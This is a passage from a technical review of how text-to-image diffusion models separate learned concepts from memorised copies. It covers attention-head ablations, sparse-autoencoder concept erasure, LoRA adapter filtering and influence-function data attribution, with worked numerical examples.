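An image with five yes answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores $5 \times 4/25 \times 100 = 80$. If both concepts get five, the score is 0. They counted a score above 36 as dominance, because three quarters of the images from a set of balanced prompts scored 36 or lower. They then collected 300 LAION captions for which at least seven out of ten images scored above 36. In a check on 300 images, the program's classification matched that of most human raters for 85% of the dominance images and 90% of the balanced ones.

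They tested the explanation by teaching the model new concepts. They gathered photographs of Neuschwanstein, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum and labelled them "sks castle", "sks mountain" and "sks arena", where "sks" is a token with no useful meaning. For each landmark, they made five sets of 120 images, ranging from nearly identical to fairly varied, by requiring a CLIP similarity of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 or 0.75. They retrained the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 separately on each set for 100 passes and left the text encoder unchanged.

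They then combined each new concept with other things, as in "a sks castle with a fountain nearby", and also reversed the order. They used 100 prompts per concept and generated ten images for each prompt. The more uniform the training images, the more the new concept tended to dominate. In version 1.4, the mountain's average score was about 30 points higher with the most uniform set than with the most varied one. In version 2.1, it was about 7 points higher. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of landmark and model, but not for the arena in version 2.1, where the scores hardly varied. Jeong and Lee found the same pattern for a cartoon character and for Van Gogh's style.

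This is good evidence that low variety can cause dominance, since the researchers controlled the training images. Low variety explains the results for the original 300 prompts less well. In LAION, the typical distance between two images of the same landmark was 0.308, compared with 0.467 for everyday objects. For artists it was 0.466, almost the same as for objects, even though artists' styles are among the dominant concepts in the collection.

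The experiment also suggests that concepts and memorised images may differ only in degree. A model learns a flexible concept from a varied set of castles and one fixed view from a nearly uniform set, and it can learn a single photograph from many copies of it. The most uniform sets may have caused some memorisation, because training 100 times on 120 almost identical photographs resembles the duplication that leads to copying. Jeong and Lee measured dominance in these models, not copying, so it is unclear how much the two coincided.

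Wen and colleagues had found that the text changes the denoiser's first prediction most for memorised prompts. Jeong and Lee found that dominance prompts fall between memorised and balanced ones on this measure, which also fits this view.

### Attention heads for copying and for dominance

Jeong and Lee then compared the two effects by changing one cross-attention head at a time. For each prompt, they tried every head in all 16 layers. They counted the prompt as fixed if changing any single head produced both a large visible change in the image, measured with LPIPS, and a low score for copying or dominance.

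| Prompts | Model | Required LPIPS | Other requirement | Fixed by one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Above 0.6 | SSCD below 0.5 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Above 0.5 | Dominance score below 36 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Above 0.5 | Dominance score below 36 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Jeong and Lee next changed random pairs and groups of three heads within each of the first six layers. For memorised prompts, changing more heads stopped more copies and seldom ruined the image. For dominance prompts, changing more heads mostly produced more damaged images in version 1.4, and in version 2.1 most images still showed the same imbalance. The contrast was similar when they changed the heads only during the early denoising steps. They conclude that copying tends to depend on a few heads, while dominance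 depends on many.

The results for groups of heads support this conclusion, but the percentages in the table exaggerate the contrast because the two criteria don't measure equally difficult changes. An image no longer counts as a copy once it is different enough. Dominance usually ends only if something missing, such as the coaster, appears, which is harder to bring about. The score would also fall if the castle disappeared.

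The criterion for memorised prompts is also easy to meet for template copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues count 388 of the usual 500 prompts as template prompts, and the match with the 388 fixed prompts is probably a coincidence. If Jeong and Lee used the same prompts and compared each image with its caption's training image, most template prompts already scored far below 0.5 on SSCD before any change. For these prompts, a large enough visible change would count as success even if the copied part remained.

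Trying every head also makes a chance success more likely. If each of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an independent 0.5% chance of producing a passing image by chance, the probability of at least one success would be $1 - 0.995^{128}$, or about 47%, close to the 45.3% for dominance prompts. A real effect may well account for most of the successes, but changing other parts of the model at random the same number of times would give a baseline.

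Jeong and Lee multiplied the numbers that go into the softmax by 0.00001. This makes them all nearly zero, so the head gives almost the same weight to each of the 77 tokens. The head no longer selects particular words, but it isn't fully switched off, because it still passes on an average of the tokens' value vectors. Lian and colleagues reduced the heads' outputs directly, so the two experiments could produce different results for the same head.

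Copying and dominance involve similar layers. In both cases, changing one head worked mainly in the first six layers, which are the down blocks where NeMo also finds most of its neurons. Changing heads in layers 8 to 10 had little effect, even though the dominant concept received more attention there than any other token for 253 of the 300 prompts in version 1.4. Strengthening attention to the missing concept and weakening attention to the dominant one lowered the average dominance score only from 80.08 to 74.76.

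Similar layers could still contain different heads. Jeong and Lee tested every head with both kinds of prompt, so they could count how often turning off the same head fixed both problems, but they report the results only by layer. That count would directly measure the overlap between heads for copying and heads for dominance. It would not show which heads the model needs to draw the castle at all, since a head can be essential for the castle even if turning it off doesn't make the coaster appear.

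### A test that could decide

A better test would start with one subject for which the model has both a memorised image and a general ability, such as podcast covers. Researchers would search the same layers for two sets of neurons, one that the memorised caption needs and one that ordinary podcast prompts need. They would switch off each set separately, as well as a random set of the same size, and measure two things each time:

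- how often the memorised caption still produces a copy, with an SSCD score above 0.7
- how often ordinary prompts still produce a podcast cover

The next table shows three possible outcomes, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the percentage of copies, and the second is the percentage of ordinary images that show a podcast cover.

| Neurons switched off | Separate neurons | Same neurons | Copy also needs the concept |
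|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 90 | 95 / 90 | 95 / 90 |
| Random | 94 / 89 | 94 / 89 | 94 / 89 |
| Memorisation neurons | 5 / 88 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 88 |
| Concept neurons | 92 / 15 | 6 / 15 | 6 / 15 |

Each set of neurons affects only one of the two measurements if the sets are separate, and both if they are the same. In the last column, producing the copy requires the neurons for podcast covers and some others that ordinary covers don't require.

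NeMo's CLIP scores suggest that switching off memorisation neurons usually gives something like 5 / 88, which fits both the first and the last column. Only the bottom row can distinguish them, so the most useful missing experiment is to switch off the concept neurons and try the memorised caption. Neuron 25 is a reason to expect that the model would often stop copying the image, but nobody has yet tested whether neuron 25 is a concept neuron.

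The random neurons need to be chosen carefully because copying is easy to disrupt. Lian and colleagues found that even intervening on random attention heads reduced it moderately. Concept neurons are probably very active for a podcast caption, so switching them off may disturb a layer more than switching off the same number of random neurons, and the larger disturbance alone could stop the copying. To rule this out, the random neurons should be about as active for the memorised caption as the concept neurons are. Concept neurons for an unrelated subject, such as churches, would be a useful second control, and switching them off should leave the podcast copy intact.

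Liao and colleagues taught the model a new subject by retraining selected weights. As a control, they retrained the same number of randomly chosen weights, and the model learned the subject noticeably worse. This is evidence that the choice of weights matters for learning a subject, but they did not test whether the selected weights also matter for reproducing memorised images.

The test should use verbatim prompts, since SSCD is unreliable for template copies. It should cover several subjects, because one podcast cover might be unusual, and include prompts on unrelated subjects to detect whether the model has become worse at drawing in general. A vision-language model like the one Jeong and Lee used could check whether the subject is present, and people could review a sample of its answers.

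For feed-forward weights, most of the tools already exist, because Chavhan and colleagues have published the code for both searches. Researchers could run one search on memorised captions and the other on ordinary captions about the same subjects, using captions about other subjects as the reference for both. They could then separately delete the weights found only by the first search, those found only by the second, and those found by both. If deleting the shared weights stopped the model from copying memorised images and also removed the subject, while deleting equally large sets of other weights did neither, the two searches would have found a part of the model used both for reproducing memorised images and for depicting the subject.

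## Would other units separate concepts from copies better than single neurons?

If neuron 25 helps both to draw people in general and to copy one particular portrait, no contrast set can assign it to only one function. A different unit might separate the two better. Whole attention heads contain dozens of neurons, so they probably mix even more functions. Some researchers instead describe a concept as a direction that combines many neurons, and others look for directions in the weights themselves.

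### Neurons with several meanings

The clearest examples of neurons that respond to several kinds of image come from networks that recognise images rather than generate them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *DUNE* (2026) sorted the images that activate each unit of DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into general-purpose vectors. Each unit responded to between one and eight kinds. These examples illustrate a range but don't show how common such neurons are.

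The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this mainly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many of them. A single neuron therefore takes part in several concepts.

Suppose two neurons represent a castle as (0.8, 0.6) and a coaster as (0.6, −0.8). Switching off the first neuron turns the castle into (0, 0.6), which leaves $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of its strength along the castle direction. The coaster becomes (0, −0.8) and keeps 64% of its strength along its own direction. Switching off the second neuron instead leaves 64% of the castle and 36% of the coaster. Either choice weakens both without fully removing the castle. Subtracting the component along the castle direction removes the castle and leaves the coaster unchanged, because the two directions are perpendicular.

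For the value layers, where NeMo searches, the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. Nothing nonlinear acts on a single value neuron before the output matrix $W_O$ recombines it with the others in its head. One could therefore multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix $R$ and undo the change in the output matrix:

$$(yW_VR)(R^{-1}W_O) = yW_VW_O$$

The altered model would draw the same pictures, but its neurons would respond to different things, and NeMo would probably return a different list. The middle neurons of a feed-forward layer are less arbitrary because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes a network more likely to line concepts up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. NeMo often needed to disable only a few value neurons to stop copying, so either training lined up some signals with those neurons anyway, or copying is so fragile that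 disrupting part of the signal stops it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder learns useful directions without anyone naming the concepts first. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained two, one for objects and one for styles, on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that came from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and was adapted to 20 objects and 50 styles. Each autoencoder was trained on the output of one transformer block in the up blocks, which is a 16 by 16 grid of image positions with 1,280 numbers at each. The vector $x$ at one position is one training example, so 81,600 prompts and 50 denoising steps give about a billion examples per block.

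The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ from those few:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a smaller second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

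Without the second term, many features would stop activating altogether. The term uses these dead features in a reconstruction too, so that training may make them useful. After training, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations.

To match features to a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja compare images of it with images of other things. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at a given denoising step, its score is

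$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not } c)}$$

A feature that makes up 4% of all feature activation in images of bears and 1% in other images scores 0.03. The score depends on the other images used for comparison, as it does for neurons.

The method then changes the highest-scoring features while the model generates an image. Wherever such a feature is more active than its overall average, the method replaces its activation:

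$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_i(c)\,z_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

This goes further than setting the feature to zero. With $\gamma = -1$, an average of 2 and an activation of 3, the new value is −6, so the intervention lowers the feature by 9, whereas removing it would lower it by 3. Success therefore shows that the direction can suppress bears, but not that it is necessary for generating them. The intervention leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

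### Does one feature serve one concept?

An average of 1.9 features per object was enough for a simple classifier to recognise the object at most denoising steps. But the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so information about the objects is spread widely across the features.

Blocking the selected features worked very well for styles, but objects were harder to isolate. When a style was erased, it disappeared from 96.76% of images, and a classifier still recognised the other styles in 98.70% and the objects in 98.10%.

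Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, attribute the difficulty to feature splitting, in which several features of an autoencoder respond to the same concept. Their remedy is to tell the autoencoder which feature should represent what. They take an autoencoder trained in the usual way, assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with an extra loss for every concept present in the prompt:

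$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

Here $v_c$ is the assigned feature's value before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. The loss is small only if the assigned feature responds strongly. Another term penalises correlation between object features and style features. For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Erasing an object then required changing one feature, and finding good settings took 7 trials instead of 210.

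| Method for erasing objects | Erased object gone | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, original test | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |
| SAeUron, repeated by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |
| SalUn (retrains selected weights) | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

SAEmnesia clearly improves on SAeUron. SalUn, which edits the model's own weights, removes objects less often than SAEmnesia but preserves other content better, so feature-based methods don't outperform weight-based ones on every measure.

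The researchers also imposed the one-to-one match in SAEmnesia. They did not change the diffusion model, so the result shows that one direction can be enough to suppress flowers, not that the model stores the concept of flowers in one place. Similar concepts, such as dogs and cats, still interfere with each other. When Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects together, 92.4% of the images lost their target, but recognition of everything else averaged only 60.9%.

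Cywiński and Deja reported that UnlearnDiffAtk, which had often restored objects removed by ConceptPrune and CAD, barely affected their method, SAeUron. In the later test on objects, the attack cut SAeUron's success rate from 83.70% to 34.20% and SAEmnesia's from 97.60% to 57.50%. The model could evidently still draw many of the objects while activating the blocked features too weakly for the intervention to stop them.

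Two other studies compared features with neurons directly. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on a layer about halfway through FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of a 12-billion-parameter transformer. The autoencoder had 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time. More than 99% of the features were dead at first, but rescaling the activations reduced that share to below 30%.

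The researchers then showed a vision-language model the images that most activated a feature, with the active regions painted blue, and had it write a description. A second program used the description to judge whether other images belonged to the feature. Feed-forward neurons generally scored lower than features, although a few scored extremely well. The test measures how easily a description fits, and the researchers warn that it may reward simple properties such as colour.

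Adding a feature's direction to the activations often had the expected effect, but not for every prompt. For example, adding the direction for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a direction removed only small details. A feature can therefore respond reliably to a concept without giving much control over it.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, compared features with neurons as ways to control images in SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. They generated two images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, and transferred the most distinctive features of one image into the other. Each of the four blocks had 5,120 features, compared with 51,200 neurons. Across 296 pairs of prompts in nine kinds of edit, features brought the image closer to the new prompt than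 neurons did for the same amount of visible change, except when the edit was deleting an object. That edit is the most like switching off a concept, and the object sometimes moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing.

Concepts can share features as well. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing in Text-to-Image*, trained an autoencoder on the text encoder and found that a concept usually consists of several features. "Nudity" and "person", for example, share features for the human body, so to erase a concept the researchers block only those of its features that don't respond to any concept on a list they want to keep. The same method could be tried on memorised captions, but it couldn't stop the optimised embeddings that brought back Kowalczuk and colleagues' images, because those embeddings bypass the text encoder.

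### Would a memorised image get its own feature?

No published study appears to have used a sparse autoencoder to look for a feature tied to one memorised image. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would probably miss such a feature.

Surkov and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million vectors. A memorised caption that occurred once would supply 256 of them, while a subject in 1% of the prompts would occur 15,000 times. With only 5,120 features, training would benefit far more from a feature for the subject than from one for the caption. The prompts also came from LAION-COCO, which replaces the original captions with machine-written ones, so the exact wording that triggers a copy would usually be missing. *SAeUron* gives some indirect support for this reasoning, since it was less accurate on concepts missing from its autoencoder's training data.

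Even if training produced a feature for one photograph, later filtering could discard it. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 autoencoders for two transformer-based image generators and found that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while using few of its available features. Its search index includes only features that are active in at least 64 different images. This threshold makes sense for finding "red dress", but it would exclude a feature that is active in only one photograph.

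However, rarity might not matter if memorised images produce unusually large activations. The loss squares the error, so activations ten times as large can count a hundred times as much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, found a similar effect in raw activations, without an autoencoder.

They began with a small denoiser that has one hidden layer:

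$$f(x) = W_2\,[W_1^{T}x]_+$$

The brackets set negative values to zero. For well-separated training images, and at least as many hidden neurons as images, they proved that training has a local solution in which each image $x_i$ has a neuron to itself. Both the incoming and the outgoing weights of that neuron are a scaled copy of the image. With noise of size $\sigma$ and no penalty on large weights, the neuron turns a noisy version of its image into roughly

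$$\frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{\lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \sigma^2}\,x_i$$

For an image vector of length 10 and $\sigma = 1$, the output is about 0.99 times the original image. A neuron like this both detects the image and stores it, so switching it off would remove both functions. If the training data contain some duplicated images and many varied ones, a similar solution has one neuron for each duplicated image and groups of neurons for the varied ones. Copies and concepts would then use different neurons in the same layer.

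The theory describes a network far simpler than Stable Diffusion, but some of its predictions also held in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Memorised images produced very high activations in a few neurons of an intermediate layer, while new images produced more even activations. The standard deviation of the activations separated 500 memorised samples from 500 others with an AUC of 0.987. Wen and colleagues' method did practically as well in this test, with 0.986, but it needs the prompt and this one doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of diffusion model.

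The measurement works without the caption, so it is evidence of a response to the picture itself. That makes it a promising way to look for where the picture is stored, rather than what triggers the copy. But the standard deviation measures only how uneven the activations are. The researchers did not test whether each image has its own set of active neurons, or whether switching those neurons off prevents the copy. Some of the unevenness could also come from the kind of picture, if plain product photographs are more common among the memorised images.

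An autoencoder built to separate concepts from copies would need activations from memorised captions with many seeds, along with ordinary images of the same subjects. If a feature responded to one photograph but not to similar ones, researchers could block it and then search for an optimised embedding that still reproduces the photograph.

### Directions in the weights

In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the changes that LoRA's small matrices make to a model's weights, rather than in its activations. People share these matrices as files called adapters, which add a style or character to a model. An adapter can also memorise its training images, and a person who downloads it usually has neither those images nor their captions. NeMo and weight pruning both need a memorised prompt to start from, but Yu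 and colleagues' method uses only the weights.

Their method, Base-Anchored Filtering or BAF, splits the change to each weight matrix into channels:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each channel detects one input direction $v_i$ and adds one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. BAF splits the original model's matrix in the same way and keeps its strongest $K$ directions, enough to account for 85% of the sum of squared strengths. The anchoring score measures how much of a channel lies within these directions:

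$$a_i = \lVert P_L u_i\rVert^2 \cdot \lVert P_R v_i\rVert^2$$

$P_L$ and $P_R$ project onto the original model's strongest output and input directions. For an $m \times n$ matrix, a random channel would score $K^2/(mn)$ on average. The hard version of BAF removes every channel that scores below that value, and the soft version multiplies each channel by its score.

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and $K = 500$, the random value is 0.25. A channel with 80% of its squared length inside the output directions and 70% inside the input directions scores $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so the hard version keeps it. A channel with 40% and 50% scores 0.20, so the hard version removes it. The soft version would reduce the two channels to 56% and 20% of their strength.

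Yu and colleagues tested the idea that an adapter learns a general style by reusing directions the model already has, but needs new ones to copy an image. They trained adapters on data in which 50 images appeared 50 times each, then ran each half of the adapter separately. With only the high-scoring channels, the images were no more similar to the repeated ones than the original model's images were. With only the low-scoring channels, the copying stayed strong and the images looked worse. This is better evidence than switching off neurons usually gives, because it shows that the low-scoring channels can produce the close resemblance without the others. However, they measured similarity here with CLIP, which is less suited to detecting copies than SSCD.

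The main experiments used SSCD. AMG, in the last column, steers generation away from the training images and so needs access to them.

| Adapter's training images | Model | Unfiltered | BAF, hard | BAF, soft | AMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Pokémon | SDXL | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
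| Celebrity faces | SDXL | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| LAION art | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| LAION art | SDXL | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

BAF reduced copying in every case and came close to AMG without access to any training images. But it doesn't reliably stop copying. For celebrity faces in SDXL, the average score of 0.67 is just below the usual threshold of 0.7, so many individual images are probably still above it.

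It is also unclear how much of the intended style survives. The CLIP score mostly rose after filtering (for faces in SDXL, from 29.03 to 32.36 with the hard version, with scores multiplied by 100), and so did an automatic rating of how attractive the images look. Both could rise just because a weaker adapter changes the original model's output less. The soft version weakens every channel to some extent, and the six methods in the main comparison don't include running the whole adapter at lower strength. A direct check would be to test whether the filtered adapter still draws new creatures in the Pokémon style.

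The last experiment strengthens this doubt. Yu and colleagues downloaded 20 adapters for FLUX from the sharing site Civitai, including some for anime characters and celebrities. Ten people judged whether BAF or one of four other methods best suppressed the copyrighted character, and BAF came first for all 20 adapters. But an adapter for the character Goku is made to draw him in new poses and scenes, so if BAF removes the character, it removes a concept and not just a copy of one picture.

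The anchoring score may therefore separate what is new to the model from what is familiar, and both a new character and a copied photograph can be new. This also limits what BAF can reveal about Stable Diffusion's own memorised images, because the model learned them in the same training as everything else and there are no earlier weights to compare them with.

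## Can tracing an output to its training images tell a concept from a copy?

CAD and the other methods covered so far score parts of the model. Another kind of attribution method scores training images by how much each contributed to an output. A copied podcast cover should trace back to one image or its duplicates, and a new cover to many different images. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes memorisation as the special case where a few nearly identical training images are responsible for an output.

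### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an image's contribution is to train the model again without it and see what changes. For Stable Diffusion, that would take a full training run per image. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. Let $\mathcal{V}$ measure how badly the model produces the output in question, for example its denoising error on that picture. The influence of training image $x_i$ is

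$$\mathcal{I}(x_i, \mathcal{V}) = g_{\mathcal{V}}^{T} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on that image, $g_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{V}$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The product $H^{-1}g_i$ estimates how the weights would shift if the image had been missing, and $g_{\mathcal{V}}$ converts that shift into a change in $\mathcal{V}$. The score therefore estimates how much worse the model would be at this output if this image had counted less in training.

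Suppose a model has a single weight, with $H = 4$, $g_i = 2$ and $g_{\mathcal{V}} = 0.6$. Leaving the image out would shift the weight by $2/4 = 0.5$ and raise the error by 0.3, so the image helped. An image with a gradient of −1 has an influence of −0.15, so leaving it out would lower the error.

For 860 million weights, the Hessian would have over $7\times10^{17}$ entries. TRAK makes the calculation feasible by using a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It also treats the model as linear in its weights. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this adds substantial error but still separates highly influential images from uninfluential ones, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any score. If the lists are too short, however, even this separation can be lost.

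Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models and checked it by retraining. For each of 50 generated images per dataset, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring training images, trained a new model, and used it for 100 of the 1,000 denoising steps. Removing these images changed the results more than removing the images that looked most similar, so the scores measure more than resemblance. They didn't try removing fewer than 200, so the test can't establish how few images an ordinary picture depends on.

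They also found that the influence of training images changes during generation. In one example, the picture became recognisable as a horse between about steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. As the horse began to appear, the training images with a positive influence on the output showed horses. Once the horse was settled, the images with a negative influence also showed horses, probably because they now affected details such as its colour.

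### Attributing one concept in a picture

An influence score for a whole picture combines all the concepts in it. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, TRAK finds other pencil drawings but misses images of Pikachu. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the influence formula but replaces both of its losses, one for the training image and one for the output. In earlier methods, the two losses usually measured the same thing.

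Let $c$ be the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and $c_-$ the prompt "pencil drawing". The effect of the word "Pikachu" on the predicted noise is

$$d = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-)$$

The new utility loss, which takes the place of $\mathcal{V}$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + \lambda_c d\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\big\rVert_2^2$$

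The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means the calculation treats the bracket as a fixed target. If $J$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights, the gradient of this loss is $-2\lambda_c J^{T}d$. Gradient descent on this loss would move the model's prediction further in the direction of Pikachu.

The training loss has the same form, with a different direction in place of $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + \lambda_t \nabla_{x_t}\lVert \hat x_0 - x_i\rVert^2\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\big\rVert_2^2$$

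Here $\hat x_0$ is the model's current estimate of the finished image. Lowering this loss pulls the estimate towards training image $x_i$. A training image scores highly if the weight changes that would pull the estimate towards it are similar to those that would strengthen the Pikachu concept.

Park and colleagues also made the gradients less noisy by replacing random noise with DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from the image, and by scaling the gradient at each denoising step to length 1. The method can score a concept as it appears in one picture (local attribution) or across everything the model generates (global attribution).

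Their first test used 10,000 simple pictures of red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. The trained model could still draw a red triangle, and they looked for the training images that its shape and colour came from. The second test used face photographs from CelebA-HQ, with no smiling men in glasses. The table shows the share of the ten highest-scoring training images that had the right property. DAS and D-TRAK are versions of TRAK that use other losses.

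| Method | Red triangle, shape | Red triangle, colour | Red triangle, average | Smiling man in glasses, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The older methods produce one list per picture, and no training image is both red and a triangle. A single list therefore can't average more than 0.50 in the first test, or more than two thirds in the second, where each training face has at most two of the three properties. DAS reached both limits. Concept-TRAK does better because it makes a separate list for each property. For combinations that occurred in training, DAS matched Concept-TRAK on shapes and scored slightly higher on faces (0.96 against 0.92).

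*Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which D-TRAK found the colour almost perfectly but missed the shape, the reverse of its result here. The property a whole-image method picks up apparently depends on the set-up.

The third test was AbC, a benchmark from *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023). A model learns a new concept from example images and generates pictures of it in new styles and settings, and the attribution method must then find the examples among unrelated images. Park and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 100,000 LAION images. On 48 of the generated pictures, recall in the top ten rose from 0.04 with TRAK to 0.335 with both new losses. Adding DDIM inversion raised it to 0.564, and then scaling the gradients raised it to 0.955. About two thirds of the total gain came when these two steps were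 added to the new losses, and the researchers don't report how the old losses would do with them.

Park and colleagues also changed the benchmark in a way that makes the result harder to interpret. The original benchmark retrains the model on the examples, but they learned only a vector for a new token and left the weights unchanged. An influence function estimates effects that pass through the weights, and the examples had no such effects here. The high recall is good evidence that Concept-TRAK finds images that match a concept, but weak evidence that it measures their influence.

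Concept-TRAK's advantage over older methods in global attribution depends on the test. With gradients averaged over 256 generated images, it scored 0.91 on AbC, compared with 0.895 for DAS and 0.89 for D-TRAK. But for prompts that combine an animal with a style, such as a cat in graffiti art, all of Concept-TRAK's top ten images for the animal contained it, compared with 12.5% for TRAK and none for DAS and D-TRAK. For single pictures of big cats and domestic cats from the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older methods found almost nothing relevant. The right animal appeared in 92.5% of Concept-TRAK's top ten images for cats and 66.2% for tigers, but only 18.8% for jaguars.

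Park and colleagues did not test Concept-TRAK by retraining a model without the images it selected. They consider this too expensive for text-to-image models, and point out that a model can still learn a concept after half the training data is removed, if enough examples remain. Their tests instead check whether the selected images contain the concept. An image of a tiger therefore counts as a mistake in a search for jaguars, even though the model may have learned to draw jaguars partly from tigers.

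### What the spread of influence could reveal

If the scores were accurate, their distribution could help to distinguish a copy from a concept. Take only the images with positive influence, and let $p_i$ be image $i$'s share of the total. The effective number of images is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If $n$ images contribute equally, the effective number is $n$. Suppose one photograph has 90% of the influence on a copied picture, and 100 other images have 0.1% each. The effective number is then $1/(0.9^2 + 100\times0.001^2) \approx 1.2$. For a new picture of a common subject, 500 different photographs might share the 90% equally, which raises the effective number to about 581. The next table adds two harder cases, again with invented numbers and the same 100 minor images.

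| Output | Images sharing 90% of the influence | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a photograph that occurs once | 1 | 1.2 |
| Copy of a photograph that occurs 50 times | 50 identical | 61 |
| New picture of a rare subject | 5 different | 6.2 |
| New picture of a common subject | 500 different | 581 |

By effective number, the duplicated photograph looks more like a concept than the rare subject does. Counting its 50 duplicates as one image brings the number back to 1.2, but that requires deciding what counts as a duplicate. The shop photographs that differ only in the carpet are duplicates when testing whether the model copied the room, but not when testing whether it copied the carpet. A retraining test also has to remove all the duplicates together, since a model retrained without just one of the 50 would probably still produce the copy.

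A rare subject has few training images, so an output that traces mostly to a few of them isn't necessarily a copy. The output also has to be compared with each of those images. Counting source images isn't enough for common subjects either, because a model can learn one fixed view of a landmark from many nearly identical photographs.

There is some evidence for both ends of the scale. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* added the matching training images for several memorised outputs to a million random LAION images. Each output had several similar images among these matches. They scored highly, and the scores dropped sharply after them. However, an exact match is the easiest case for any method that gives higher scores to similar images.

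*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style. The researchers chose hundreds of people and artists with different numbers of images in LAION and generated 1,000 pictures for each. The resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the subject and the model version. This fits the idea that a concept draws on many images, although the researchers compared different people and artists instead of retraining a model with more or fewer images of the same one.

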